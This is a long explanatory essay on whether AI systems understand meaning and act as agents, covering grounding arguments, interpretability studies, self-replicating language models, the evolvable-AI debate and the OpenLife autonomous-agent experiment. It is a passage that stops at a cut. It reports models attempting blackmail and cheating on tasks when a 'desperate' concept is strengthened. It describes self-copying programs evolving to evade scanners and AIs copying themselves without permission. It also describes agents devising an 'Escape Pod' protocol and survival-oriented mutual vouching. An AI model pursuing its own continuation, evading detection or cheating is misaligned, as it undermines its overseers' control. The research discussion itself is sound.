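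Now suppose the operator deletes the agent at the end of any month in which the website did badly. If the agent survives 95% of months with its own notes and 40% with the wrong ones, ΔV is 0.55, and the notes have become meaningful. Yet the agent works exactly as it did before, and it may have no information about the rule.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Deletion ends the system if it is the running agent, but makes no difference if it is the set of weights, of which there may be thousands of copies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a scientist chooses the system's boundary, the period of time and the measure of viability. They suggest looking for the boundaries and periods that give the most semantic information, which might reveal where the agents in the world are. For the website, that search might well pick out the company as the agent.

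*What does it mean to be an agent?* (Naidoo, 2023) proposes semantic information as a marker for grading and regulating AI systems. A difficulty with this proposal is that an owner could change a system's grade by changing the rule for deleting it, without altering the system.

The physical standard also measures how much information matters to a system, not what the information is about. An astronomer's beliefs about a distant galaxy may not affect how long the astronomer lives, but the word "galaxy" still means something to astronomers. Herrmann-Pillath (2021), in *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information*, tries to close this gap by combining Kolchinsky and Wolpert's approach with Peirce's theory of signs. On this account, a movement in the grass is a sign of a snake to a rabbit because it makes the rabbit run away, which helps keep it alive. The account handles this case well, but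 it works less well for beliefs about distant galaxies.

### The room and the octopus

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing is Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. When people pass in questions written in Chinese, he looks up the shapes in the book and passes back answers that seem to come from a native speaker. The man understands none of it, and a computer running the same program does only what he does. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

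*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes two common replies to Searle's Chinese room argument. According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. Searle answers that a gymnasium full of people following such rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. According to the robot reply, the program could learn what its symbols mean if it controlled a robot in a Beijing market. Searle answers that the computer inside the robot would still receive only symbols.

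*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) uses Searle's Chinese room to ask how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. This seems a better use of the argument than Searle's own. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, though the speaker does, so the fact that the man in the room doesn't understand it doesn't show whether the room as a whole does.

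Our intuitions about the Chinese room may not be reliable, because a man with a book is so unlike a language model. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps to produce one piece of a word. At one step a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to complete them.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a newer argument about learning from text alone, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. The argument is that because the octopus has never seen a coconut, its messages about coconuts have meaning only to the people who read them.

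Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away if somebody asked, say, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they use a version in which the people might never notice the change. The argument is then about whether "coconut" in the octopus's messages refers to coconuts, rather than about what the octopus can do.

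A separate objection concerns intentions. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a model's output can have meaning as English even if the model communicates nothing by it. A model would need goals of some kind to mean something by its words, so this objection belongs with the question of whether AI systems have goals.

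Several replies to the octopus thought experiment hold that text contains more information than it seems to. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text reflect the world, and that language models therefore already have an elementary grasp of meaning. If the messages often mentioned the distances between places on an island, the octopus could draw an accurate map of the island without leaving the water. But it couldn't work out from the distances alone which way was north or whether the map was a mirror image.

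*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but they have different senses because they present it in different ways. A model might carry the senses of words without their reference. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further, arguing that other symbols can ground a symbol's meaning. But *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) maintains that text is ungrounded, like other symbols, because we learn the meaning of many words from experience of the world.

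### Whether pictures would help

It is tempting to think that a model trained on pictures as well as text has solved Harnad's problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient. They separate five things that people call grounding:

- relational grounding, which connects a word to other words
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements
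- communicative grounding, in which speakers work out a shared understanding of what they are saying
- epistemic grounding, which connects a word to facts in a store of knowledge
- referential grounding, which connects it to the thing itself

Only referential grounding gets a system beyond defining symbols by other symbols. Training on captioned photographs connects the word "dog" to a pattern for pictures of dogs, but that pattern is another representation, and something still has to make it represent dogs. Harnad concedes part of this, saying that an iconic representation no more means its object than the image in a camera does.

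Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the right kind of history can connect a model's internal states to the world, and that a model trained only on text can have such a history. Biologists use a similar idea to explain why a black spot in a frog's view stands for a fly. The frog's ancestors snapped at such spots, the spots were usually flies, and eating flies helped them survive. Language models go through something comparable when developers train them further on people's ratings of their answers. If raters reward a model for saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, training strengthens an internal state partly because it corresponds to a fact about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything, only that its states can be about the world.

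This is a good account of how words could connect to things without a camera, but human ratings are a less reliable link to the world than a frog's need to catch flies. A frog that snaps at a pebble goes hungry no matter what anyone believes. But a rater who wrongly thinks Sydney is Australia's capital will reward the wrong answer, and training then fits the model to the rater's beliefs. Programs that test a model's code or check its proofs don't have this weakness.

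Language-model agents also differ from the octopus because they can act. When the website agent measures how long a page takes to load, the result comes from the server rather than from text about servers. If the agent then shrinks a picture and measures again, it can see the effect. This is weaker grounding than in Harnad's horse example, because the measurement reaches the agent as text. But the agent's words and a particular machine affect each other, and the octopus had no such connection.

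### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for categories directly inside a model. The classic experiment used Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves, such as "D3, C5", without showing it the rules or a board. After training, its preferred next move was legal about 99.99% of the time.

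The model could have done this by memorising which moves tend to follow which. To test whether it had, Li and colleagues trained probes, small separate networks that predict something from a model's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty or holding a black or white disc, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26% on a copy of the model with random weights.

#### Why changing a state shows more than reading it

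A successful probe establishes only a correlation. The clock in a train driver's cab is a good guide to where the train is, but turning back its hands doesn't move the train. Similarly, a model's activity might contain information about the board that the model doesn't use to choose a move. A powerful probe might even compute the board on its own from traces of the earlier moves.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activity so that it encoded one disc as the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves. Judged against the altered board, the model's predictions went from about 2.7 errors per position to about 0.1. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have memorised.

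*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a later study also from 2023, corrected the account of what the model encodes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. These categories were simpler to read from the model than "black" and "white", which the researchers had chosen.

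Even if one model contains an accurate map, another may not. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets, and the models did much worse when they had to take detours.

#### Concepts in large models

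The same methods now work, at least in part, on models that people use every day. In its 2024 study *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or was shown a photograph of it. When researchers greatly strengthened the pattern, the model started to describe itself as the bridge.

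Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how such patterns affect one another. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity for "Dallas" led to activity for "Texas", which combined with activity for naming a capital to produce "Austin", rather than the model linking Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The specific answer matters because random damage, if large enough, would also change the answer, but hardly ever to the capital of California. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

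By 2026, researchers were changing concepts inside models to see how they affect decisions as well as answers. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* identified patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". Strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening "calm" made blackmail less likely. This is evidence that the model uses these concepts to guide what it does, though it leaves open whether the model feels anything.

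#### Which standards these results meet

These findings closely fit Sharov's standard. Many different inputs lead to the same internal state, that state corresponds to a category, and changing the state changes the model's behavior as the category predicts. Language models therefore handle meaning on the functional reading, although their categories are sometimes patchy, as the taxi models' were.

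It is harder to show that a model meets Harnad's standard by looking inside it, because grounding depends on what connects the model to the outside world. Othello-GPT represents the board accurately, but nothing in its training distinguishes Othello from a secret code with the same rules, or a game played with discs from one played with hats. The bridge pattern comes closer to meeting the standard, since both the word and the photograph activate it. With a robot, researchers could go further by altering the pattern for "cup" and checking whether the robot then reached for a different object as well as using a different word.

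Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard also depends on an intervention, but the outcome that counts is survival. Replacing Texas with California changes Claude's answer but not its chance of existing tomorrow. Researchers could test this standard on the website agent that pays for its own computing. They would find the internal pattern that tracks its balance and scramble it in half of a large group of copies. If the scrambled copies ran out of money sooner than the others, the pattern would carry semantic information in the physical sense. The experimenters could not keep backups, because restoring the lost copies would bring ΔV back to zero.

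## Programs and machines that copy themselves and evolve

In that experiment, people would copy the website agent. An agent that copied itself would be built more like an organism. If its copies also varied, and some left more descendants than others, they would evolve. Evolution gave organisms goals that nobody set, so natural selection among self-copying programs might produce organism-like agency that no engineer designed or customer wanted.

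### A description used twice

A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a description of itself to work from. But the description is part of the machine, so a complete one would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. In the 1940s, von Neumann solved this problem by using the same description twice. The machine first follows it as instructions to build the rest of the offspring, then copies it without interpreting it and puts the copy into the offspring. Cells do much the same when they read their genes to make proteins and copy those genes letter by letter before dividing.

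The scheme also explains which changes descendants inherit. If a self-copying machine bends its arm, its offspring still gets a straight arm, because the description hasn't changed. But a mistake in copying the part of the description about arms will give different arms to the machine's grandchildren and all their descendants.

Darwinian evolution depends on copying mistakes because it needs heritable variation as well as reproduction and differences in reproductive success. If every copy is perfect, one may still leave more descendants than another by luck, but the descendants are all alike, so the population doesn't change even after a million generations. In tests, some language-model agents have reproduced by copying their own weight files, but they did not evolve.

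For decades, researchers have watched simple programs evolve. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and the copies sometimes contained random errors. Some programs soon evolved into parasites, which lacked copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. Avida, a successor from the same decade, gave programs extra processor time for solving logic problems, and some evolved the ability to solve them.

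### A language model that trains its own child

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether language models can evolve too. A language model can't normally read its own weights, so Hintze gave it a description in the form of a text, which he calls a genome. One cycle goes as follows:

1. A program that Hintze calls "the box", which plays the part of the environment, runs the genome as computer code. This code writes a second program, the trainer.
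2. The trainer builds a new language model with random weights and trains it to write out the genome.
3. The box prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes the genome from memory, one character at a time.
4. The box runs the new text as the next genome.

Mutations come from the model's uncertainty. The model gives every possible next character a probability, and the box draws one at random, so a model that has memorised its genome well rarely makes a mistake. The simplest genome had 1,791 characters. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. If every character had the same chance *u* of being wrong, then:

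$(1-u)^{1791} = \dfrac{43}{60}, \quad \text{so} \quad u \approx 0.00019$

The error rate was about one mistake in 5,400 characters. All 17 mutants were sterile, because almost any change to computer code breaks it. One, for example, saved its child under the wrong file name, and the box couldn't find it. To see whether descendants could inherit a mutation, Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the code, to the genome. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its children had the same mistake.

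Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these genomes. Hintze also described the box to other models and asked them for a genome. Five leading models succeeded, as did two publicly downloadable models with about 30 billion weights each. None of the smaller models he ran on his own machines succeeded.

### What selection keeps

To test whether selection would improve such a model, Hintze deliberately started with a poor copier. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The copier calculated its training settings from 48 "genes", each a short line of arithmetic, so a mutation in one could change a setting slightly without breaking the program.

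A population of 100 such models competed for computing power. Each had the same budget *B*. It spent an amount *C* on its own training and the rest on offspring, at a cost of *R* each. The number of offspring, rounded down, was:

$k = \dfrac{B - C}{R}$

*B* was 40 trillion arithmetic operations and *R* was 1 trillion. The next generation was 100 offspring drawn at random from all those the population had produced. Hintze did not reward accurate copying directly.

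Over 16 generations, the proportion of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for this:

| Genome | Cost of training (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the network wider. Training then required more resources, so the model had three fewer offspring, but it produced six times as many exact copies. The second mutation mainly made each training step larger. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from the ancestor through both mutations. This was a single population, but the differences in the table are so large that luck probably doesn't explain the improvement.

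In an earlier run, Hintze had favoured parents that used few resources for training, without counting their working offspring. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

#### A useful part and a neglected part

These genomes only had to copy themselves. Hintze then added a short story to one lineage, a list of 100 facts to another, and a controller for a simple game to a third. Only the controller affected which offspring continued the lineage.

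In the game, an agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so it can't tell the blocks apart from a single reading and has to remember earlier ones. The controller is a string of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter can take 12 values, which allows about $12^{64} \approx 10^{69}$ controllers. The trainer deliberately made the model uncertain about only these 64 letters, so that most mutations occurred where they could improve the controller.

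The lineage started by handling 47.5% of the blocks correctly. Within 8 steps it beat the best controller without memory, which scores 77.5%, and by step 107 it handled every block correctly, after trying only about 2,100 offspring. A simple search program without a language model improved about as fast, so the language model added no special insight into the game.

Features that did not affect selection drifted. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 characters to 1,282. In the lineage with the facts, 26 of the 100 lines had changed, and the model answered only 84 of the questions correctly. In the game lineage, where cost did not affect selection, a mutation doubled the cost of making a copy. An agent that copied itself with errors might lose its makers' safety training in the same way, unless well-behaved copies left more descendants.

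#### Copying the weights with errors

Training a new model for every offspring is slow. In another experiment, Hintze used the weights as the genome. The model wrote a program that copied its weights and changed some at random. The model had 10,761 weights, so at the highest mutation rate, 1 in 10,000, a typical copy had about one changed weight. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

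None came close to mastering the block game. The surviving models improved from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve other populations stopped mutating. In nearly all of their surviving models, a mutation had turned the end of the line of code that changes the weights into a comment, so the models copied themselves exactly.

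Selection favours this because a model that never mutates loses no children to harmful mutations. If mutations kill 10% of an ordinary model's children, then after 50 generations the non-mutating line has grown by a factor of $(1/0.9)^{50} \approx 190$ relative to the others. That line can't adapt if conditions change, but selection acts only on current survival and reproduction. Organisms never stop mutating entirely because they can't copy their genes perfectly. Hintze concludes that evolution in self-copying language models may limit itself.

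#### The cost for a real model

All these models were tiny, but Hintze also tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a real language model with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far too much text to fit in a genome, so a child has to learn from samples of its parent's writing.

A child trained on 2 billion tokens copied the genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. If guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, such a child would score 35%. Training took two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would have about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. Training 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years.

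Hintze tested only one generation at this scale but expects later ones to lose more knowledge. If each generation kept two thirds of its parent's knowledge, the fifth would have 13% of the original knowledge. The models that can write a genome are also larger than those that are practical to copy. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

In one untested approach, a model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of texts that its descendants inherit and vary. This would keep the parent's knowledge and still allow change. Hintze considers it closer to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

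### How much a replicator may borrow

Hintze argues that these models can count as copying themselves even though the box runs the code and draws the characters, because organisms also need help to reproduce. People need a mate and certain amino acids that their bodies can't make, and a virus needs its host's entire copying machinery. The box applies the same rules to every model and never decides what an offspring will be. A program that improves bus timetables by copying and changing them is different, because a timetable does nothing to produce the next one.

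The comparison with viruses is a good reply if the question is whether the models can evolve. On the functional reading, the models also construct copies of themselves that can make further copies. But the comparison doesn't help on the organisational reading, because neither a stored model nor a virus particle outside a cell maintains itself.

Hintze thinks language models come close even to autopoiesis, since they write some of the code and training data used to build language models. But this work goes into producing the next model and does nothing to maintain the model doing it.

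### Building with physical parts

Von Neumann first imagined his self-copying machine as a robot surrounded by spare parts. In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated part of this idea, which they call robot metabolism. Their robots are made of motorised bars that lengthen and shorten, with magnets at the ends. Single bars crawled together and joined into flat shapes, which then formed a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up another bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two thirds faster.

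The robot builds its own body only by attaching finished bars. People made the bars, with their motors, batteries and electronics, put them within reach and directed the movements. The robot doesn't make its own parts, as a bacterium does when it makes enzymes from sugar. The method could still be useful for repairs, since a robot that can attach a bar might also replace a broken one.

Levin and his colleagues make xenobots from the living cells of frog embryos, which stick together in clumps that swim using tiny hairs. In 2021 they reported that xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into piles, and that large enough piles became new swimming xenobots. A computer search suggested a C-shaped parent, which collected cells better and kept the process going for up to four generations.

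Xenobots build their offspring, and their cells can do far more than a motorised bar, since they feed on their own reserves and heal wounds. But people had to supply the frog cells, shape the C-shaped parents and provide fresh loose cells for each generation. A parent also passes neither material nor a description of itself to its offspring. The offspring therefore would not inherit a better shape from a parent that had one, so xenobots that reproduce in this way cannot evolve.

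### Breeders and ecosystems

A dispute began in April 2026 over whether evolution could happen outside the laboratory. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* that AI is acquiring the ingredients of Darwinian evolution. Developers already copy prompts, programs and whole models, vary them and keep the best, as in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents are also learning to write code and deploy other agents.

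Müller and colleagues describe two ways this could continue. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that spread best become common whether or not anybody wants them. Cheating, parasitism and deception then tend to evolve, as parasites did in Tierra. Like Hossaini, they think such systems could do harm well before machines match human intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence.

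The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also argues that breeders could lose control. Breeding cattle for milk and sheep for wool did not make the animals better at escaping, but breeding AI for intelligence might. Any imperfect attempt to stop self-copying programs also favours those that evade it. Suppose that 10 programs in a million can hide from a scanner that deletes 99.9% of the rest. After one scan, about 1,000 ordinary programs and 10 hidden ones remain, so the hidden ones make up about 1% of the total. After a second scan, they make up about 90%. The researchers therefore want humans to have complete control over the reproduction of AI.

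#### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July that AI is domesticated, not feral. His argument comes from a 2025 article he wrote with Simon Friederich, which Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) summarises. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Natural selection made animals selfish because selfish animals left more offspring, whereas companies and customers choose AI systems that are obedient and helpful.

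Boudry's longer essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeding programme, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues object that when anyone can download and modify a model, nobody controls its reproduction centrally. Boudry answers that nobody controlled dog breeding centrally either, and that if criminals breed AI for fraud, the harm comes from their purposes and not from blind evolution.

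Boudry also points out that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is weak evidence, because skill at chess doesn't help a program escape from a computer. Skill at writing code or persuading people could help, and developers do select for those. He makes a stronger argument when he says that being able to escape doesn't give a system any motive to do so.

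In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in computers, and that such copying could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Because the stakes are so high, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

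In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, long before anyone understood genes. He thinks precaution can do harm too, as when governments suspended a life-saving COVID vaccine over a rare side effect. He also denies that language models really deceive, because fooling someone has no effect on a model's future copies.

That last claim is too strong. As Boudry himself notes, developers retrain or withdraw models they catch deceiving people, so a model that deceives without detection is more likely to remain in use. Selection against deception therefore works only as well as the tests for it. This is still far from the evolution of a deceptive lineage, which would need many generations in which deceptive models passed on the trait and left more descendants than honest ones.

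The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry supports banning the release of self-copying agents, expects that some will eventually get loose, and accepts that they would be hard to eradicate. He compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without eliminating them. The two sides mainly disagree about how near the danger is. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators would need measurable limits to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. One candidate measure is the proportion of new copies that start without a person's approval.

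#### An experiment with breeding

A breeder can control reproduction and still get an unwanted result. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put 20 agents in a simulated market for arithmetic. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a new agent whose instructions were a rewritten version of a successful agent's.

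In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In another, agents paid nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for each token they wrote. As a control, the researchers ran a version without payments, in which they removed and copied agents at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
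|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an average agent at first lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" survived longer but got nearly everything wrong, because the model has to write out its working to do hard arithmetic. The market did not reward wrong answers. The agents did not know the rules and had no memory, so they could not have planned to survive this way.

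Accuracy also rose in the control, which had no selection, though not by a statistically significant amount. The model that rewrote the instructions may tend to add advice about being careful. Without the control, all of the rise in the first market would have seemed due to selection.

The experiment was breeding, since people set the payments and a program made the copies. It supports Müller and colleagues' warning that breeding can go wrong, but not the claim that AI is becoming feral. A breeder who checked the answers would have noticed this problem at once, but a fault that appeared once in a million answers would be much harder to find.

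#### How fast agents could evolve

Biological evolution has to wait for random mutations. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects AI evolution to be radically different, because AI systems could design their descendants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speeds in a simple model. In each generation only one of two actions, *a* or *b*, leads to offspring, and *a* is the right one with probability *p*. A lineage in which a share *f* of the members choose *a* grows fastest in the long run if *f* equals *p*. Otherwise it loses growth in each generation, by an average amount (on a logarithmic scale) of:

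$p\log\dfrac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\dfrac{1-p}{1-f}$

Suppose *a* used to be right half the time but is now right 80% of the time. Compared with a lineage that changes at once, one that keeps the old half-and-half split loses 0.19 per generation in the natural log of its size, and after ten generations it is typically about a seventh as large.

In Darwinian evolution, members of a population with the right behaviour have to outgrow the others, which can take an extremely long time if they are rare at first. Lamarckian evolution avoids this delay because members pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they also produce several versions of themselves, test them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove that each method is faster than the one before it if learning is effective enough.

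The extra speed helps only if the tests are right. If an agent's test still assumes that *a* succeeds half the time, the agent quickly reaches the half-and-half split and scores very well, but it keeps losing 0.19 per generation no matter how many versions it tests. Natural selection acts on real results, so it can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

### People and AI as one individual

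Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a major evolutionary transition, like the origin of many-celled organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that this claim is premature because the trends they cite, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution. But it accepts that a partnership between people and machines could form a new kind of individual.

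Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, works out what this would take. Evolution has often combined separate organisms into one. The ancestors of complex cells, for example, took in bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts that supply a cell's energy. For natural selection to act on such a combination as a unit, the combination itself has to reproduce and pass on its traits. Rainey describes three ways in which AI might become involved:

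- AI systems could change the conditions in which people live and have children without reproducing themselves. Current language models roughly fit this description, and it produces no new individual.
- AI systems could evolve as separate lineages and come to depend on people, and people on them.
- Children could inherit AI systems from their parents. If every child received a system based on the ones its parents used, person and AI together would have ancestors and descendants, even though nothing had changed in the human genes.

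Parents already hand down tools. Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that a hammer hardly responds to its user, while AI learns from people and affects what they do next, so people and AI could quickly come to depend on each other.

Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a new individual, but admits the whole analysis is speculative. Timing is a serious difficulty because human generations are 25 to 30 years apart, while developers replace AI models within months or a few years. A child who inherited a system would probably exchange it for a newer one long before having children, and selection can't act on traits that aren't passed from parent to child.

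Businesses could reproduce much faster. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but don't normally have offspring that resemble them. AI could change this if it stored a company's procedures and knowledge in a form that people could copy. The company that owns the website agent might open a branch by copying the agent, its notes and its instructions for training staff. If the most profitable branches opened further branches of the same kind, selection would favour whatever combination of people and software spread best. Employees might keep their jobs only as long as they fitted in with the software.

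Having created the AI would not help people either. When the complex cell evolved, one partner's descendant became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other's became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, with the AI in control.

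## Agents left to run in the open world

Suppose the website agent's operator goes away for three months and leaves the agent running with no work. The agent might stop, repeat itself or find something new to do. Short tests can't show which, because they usually start with an assigned task and end when the agent finishes it.

Long observation also shows whether an agent can pay for itself. If it starts with a balance *B*, spends *c* a day on computing and earns a smaller amount *r* a day, its money lasts for:

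$T = \dfrac{B}{c - r} \text{ days}$

An agent that starts with 600 dollars and has costs of 15 dollars a day will still be running after a week, even if it earns nothing. Without any earnings it lasts 40 days. If it earns 5 dollars a day it lasts 60 days, and if it earns 15 dollars a day it can go on indefinitely.

### Six agents with a budget

Masumori and colleagues tried this with OpenLife, a group of six language-model agents that they connected to the internet in spring 2026. Their account covers about twelve weeks, to mid-June. Nobody assigned the agents any tasks. Each started with 600 dollars and paid for every use of its language model, and the researchers counted running out of money as death.

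An agent starts on a schedule, even if nobody has written to it. It first reads files it has written about who it is and how it should act. It can then send messages, write and run code, publish on websites and take payments. Between runs, other processes sort its memories, list possible next tasks and build tools it lacks. One process reviews what the agent did and what came of it, in words rather than with a numerical score, and revises the file on how to act when a lesson keeps recurring. The agent can influence its behavior in its next run by rewriting its files, but its weights never change.

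The agent's memory is a network of short statements joined by relations such as cause and motive. The language model rates how closely two statements are related based on their meaning. In a small test of twelve questions, answers based on this network scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance. When the model was given an index of the whole memory instead, its answers scored 2.36 and used 28 times as much text, which matters to an agent that pays for every word it reads.

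### What the agents did

The first agent, sami, initially woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set their own.

The agents then produced a lot of work that nobody had asked for. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, another made animations out of text characters, and sami wrote essays. When mass posting attracted little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce and to building relationships. They also became more careful after an agent named liv ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The agents began recording how far they trusted each contact, and when one exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others received the warning. This is adaptation on the functional reading because the lessons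 lasted beyond a session. However, the researchers had no copies without memories to compare the agents with.

Some of the agents' work directly concerned survival. They built a system to vouch for one another's continuity by signing records of one another's memories. They also devised an "Escape Pod" protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agrees that its host computer has failed. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. This is mildly reassuring about instrumental convergence, but people were watching the agents, controlled their resources and could stop any of them.

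#### Self-started activity

Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 messages on the chat service Discord to measure how much the agents did on their own initiative. A message counted as a reaction if a person or another agent had written within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Nearly all the messages were reactions early on, but spontaneous messages increased steeply from late April and came to dominate.

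This measure depends on how busy the chat is. If messages from others arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance that none has arrived in the last 15 minutes is:

$P = e^{-r/4}$

An agent that wrote at random moments would seem spontaneous 14% of the time at eight messages an hour and 61% of the time at two, with no change in its behaviour. Real messages come in bursts, so these figures are only rough. The total number of messages fell after 9 May, which may partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high. The drop can't explain the share's steep rise, which began earlier.

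#### Growing differences

The agents also became easier to tell apart. The researchers took text that each agent had produced without being prompted by a message, and used a program to turn it into points in space, with similar texts close together. The silhouette score compares *a*, a text's average distance from other texts by the same agent, with *b*, its average distance from those of the nearest other agent:

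$s = \dfrac{b - a}{\max(a,b)}$

For example, if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1, *s* is 0.2. The average score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. The average stayed near zero in Discord conversations, where the agents all adopted much the same manner.

Masumori and colleagues interpret this as a difference in concerns and behaviour, and don't claim that the agents had stable personalities. The agents ran on four different models, but that would explain a constant difference better than a growing one. A likelier cause is that each agent kept rereading its own files, so an early interest in music, for example, would lead to more music. Two of the agents, sami and uro, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the researchers swapped these two agents' files and each agent began to write like the other, that would show that the files caused the difference.

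#### One sale

No agent earned enough to keep going before its 600 dollars ran out, so from 9 May the researchers kept the agents running with a basic income of 15 dollars a day.

In June, sami began selling a short book of its essays, *Living AI: 20 Essays*. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, and sami noticed about a day later. The sale brought in the first money any of the agents had earned outside the researchers' tasks, enough to pay for eight hours at the basic income rate. In a post on the website DEV Community, sami had called its own experience its "greatest weapon", because no one else could offer an autonomous AI's account of itself. This is a sensible business idea, but it depends on novelty, which will wear off if many agents write such books.

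### Why the agents became more active

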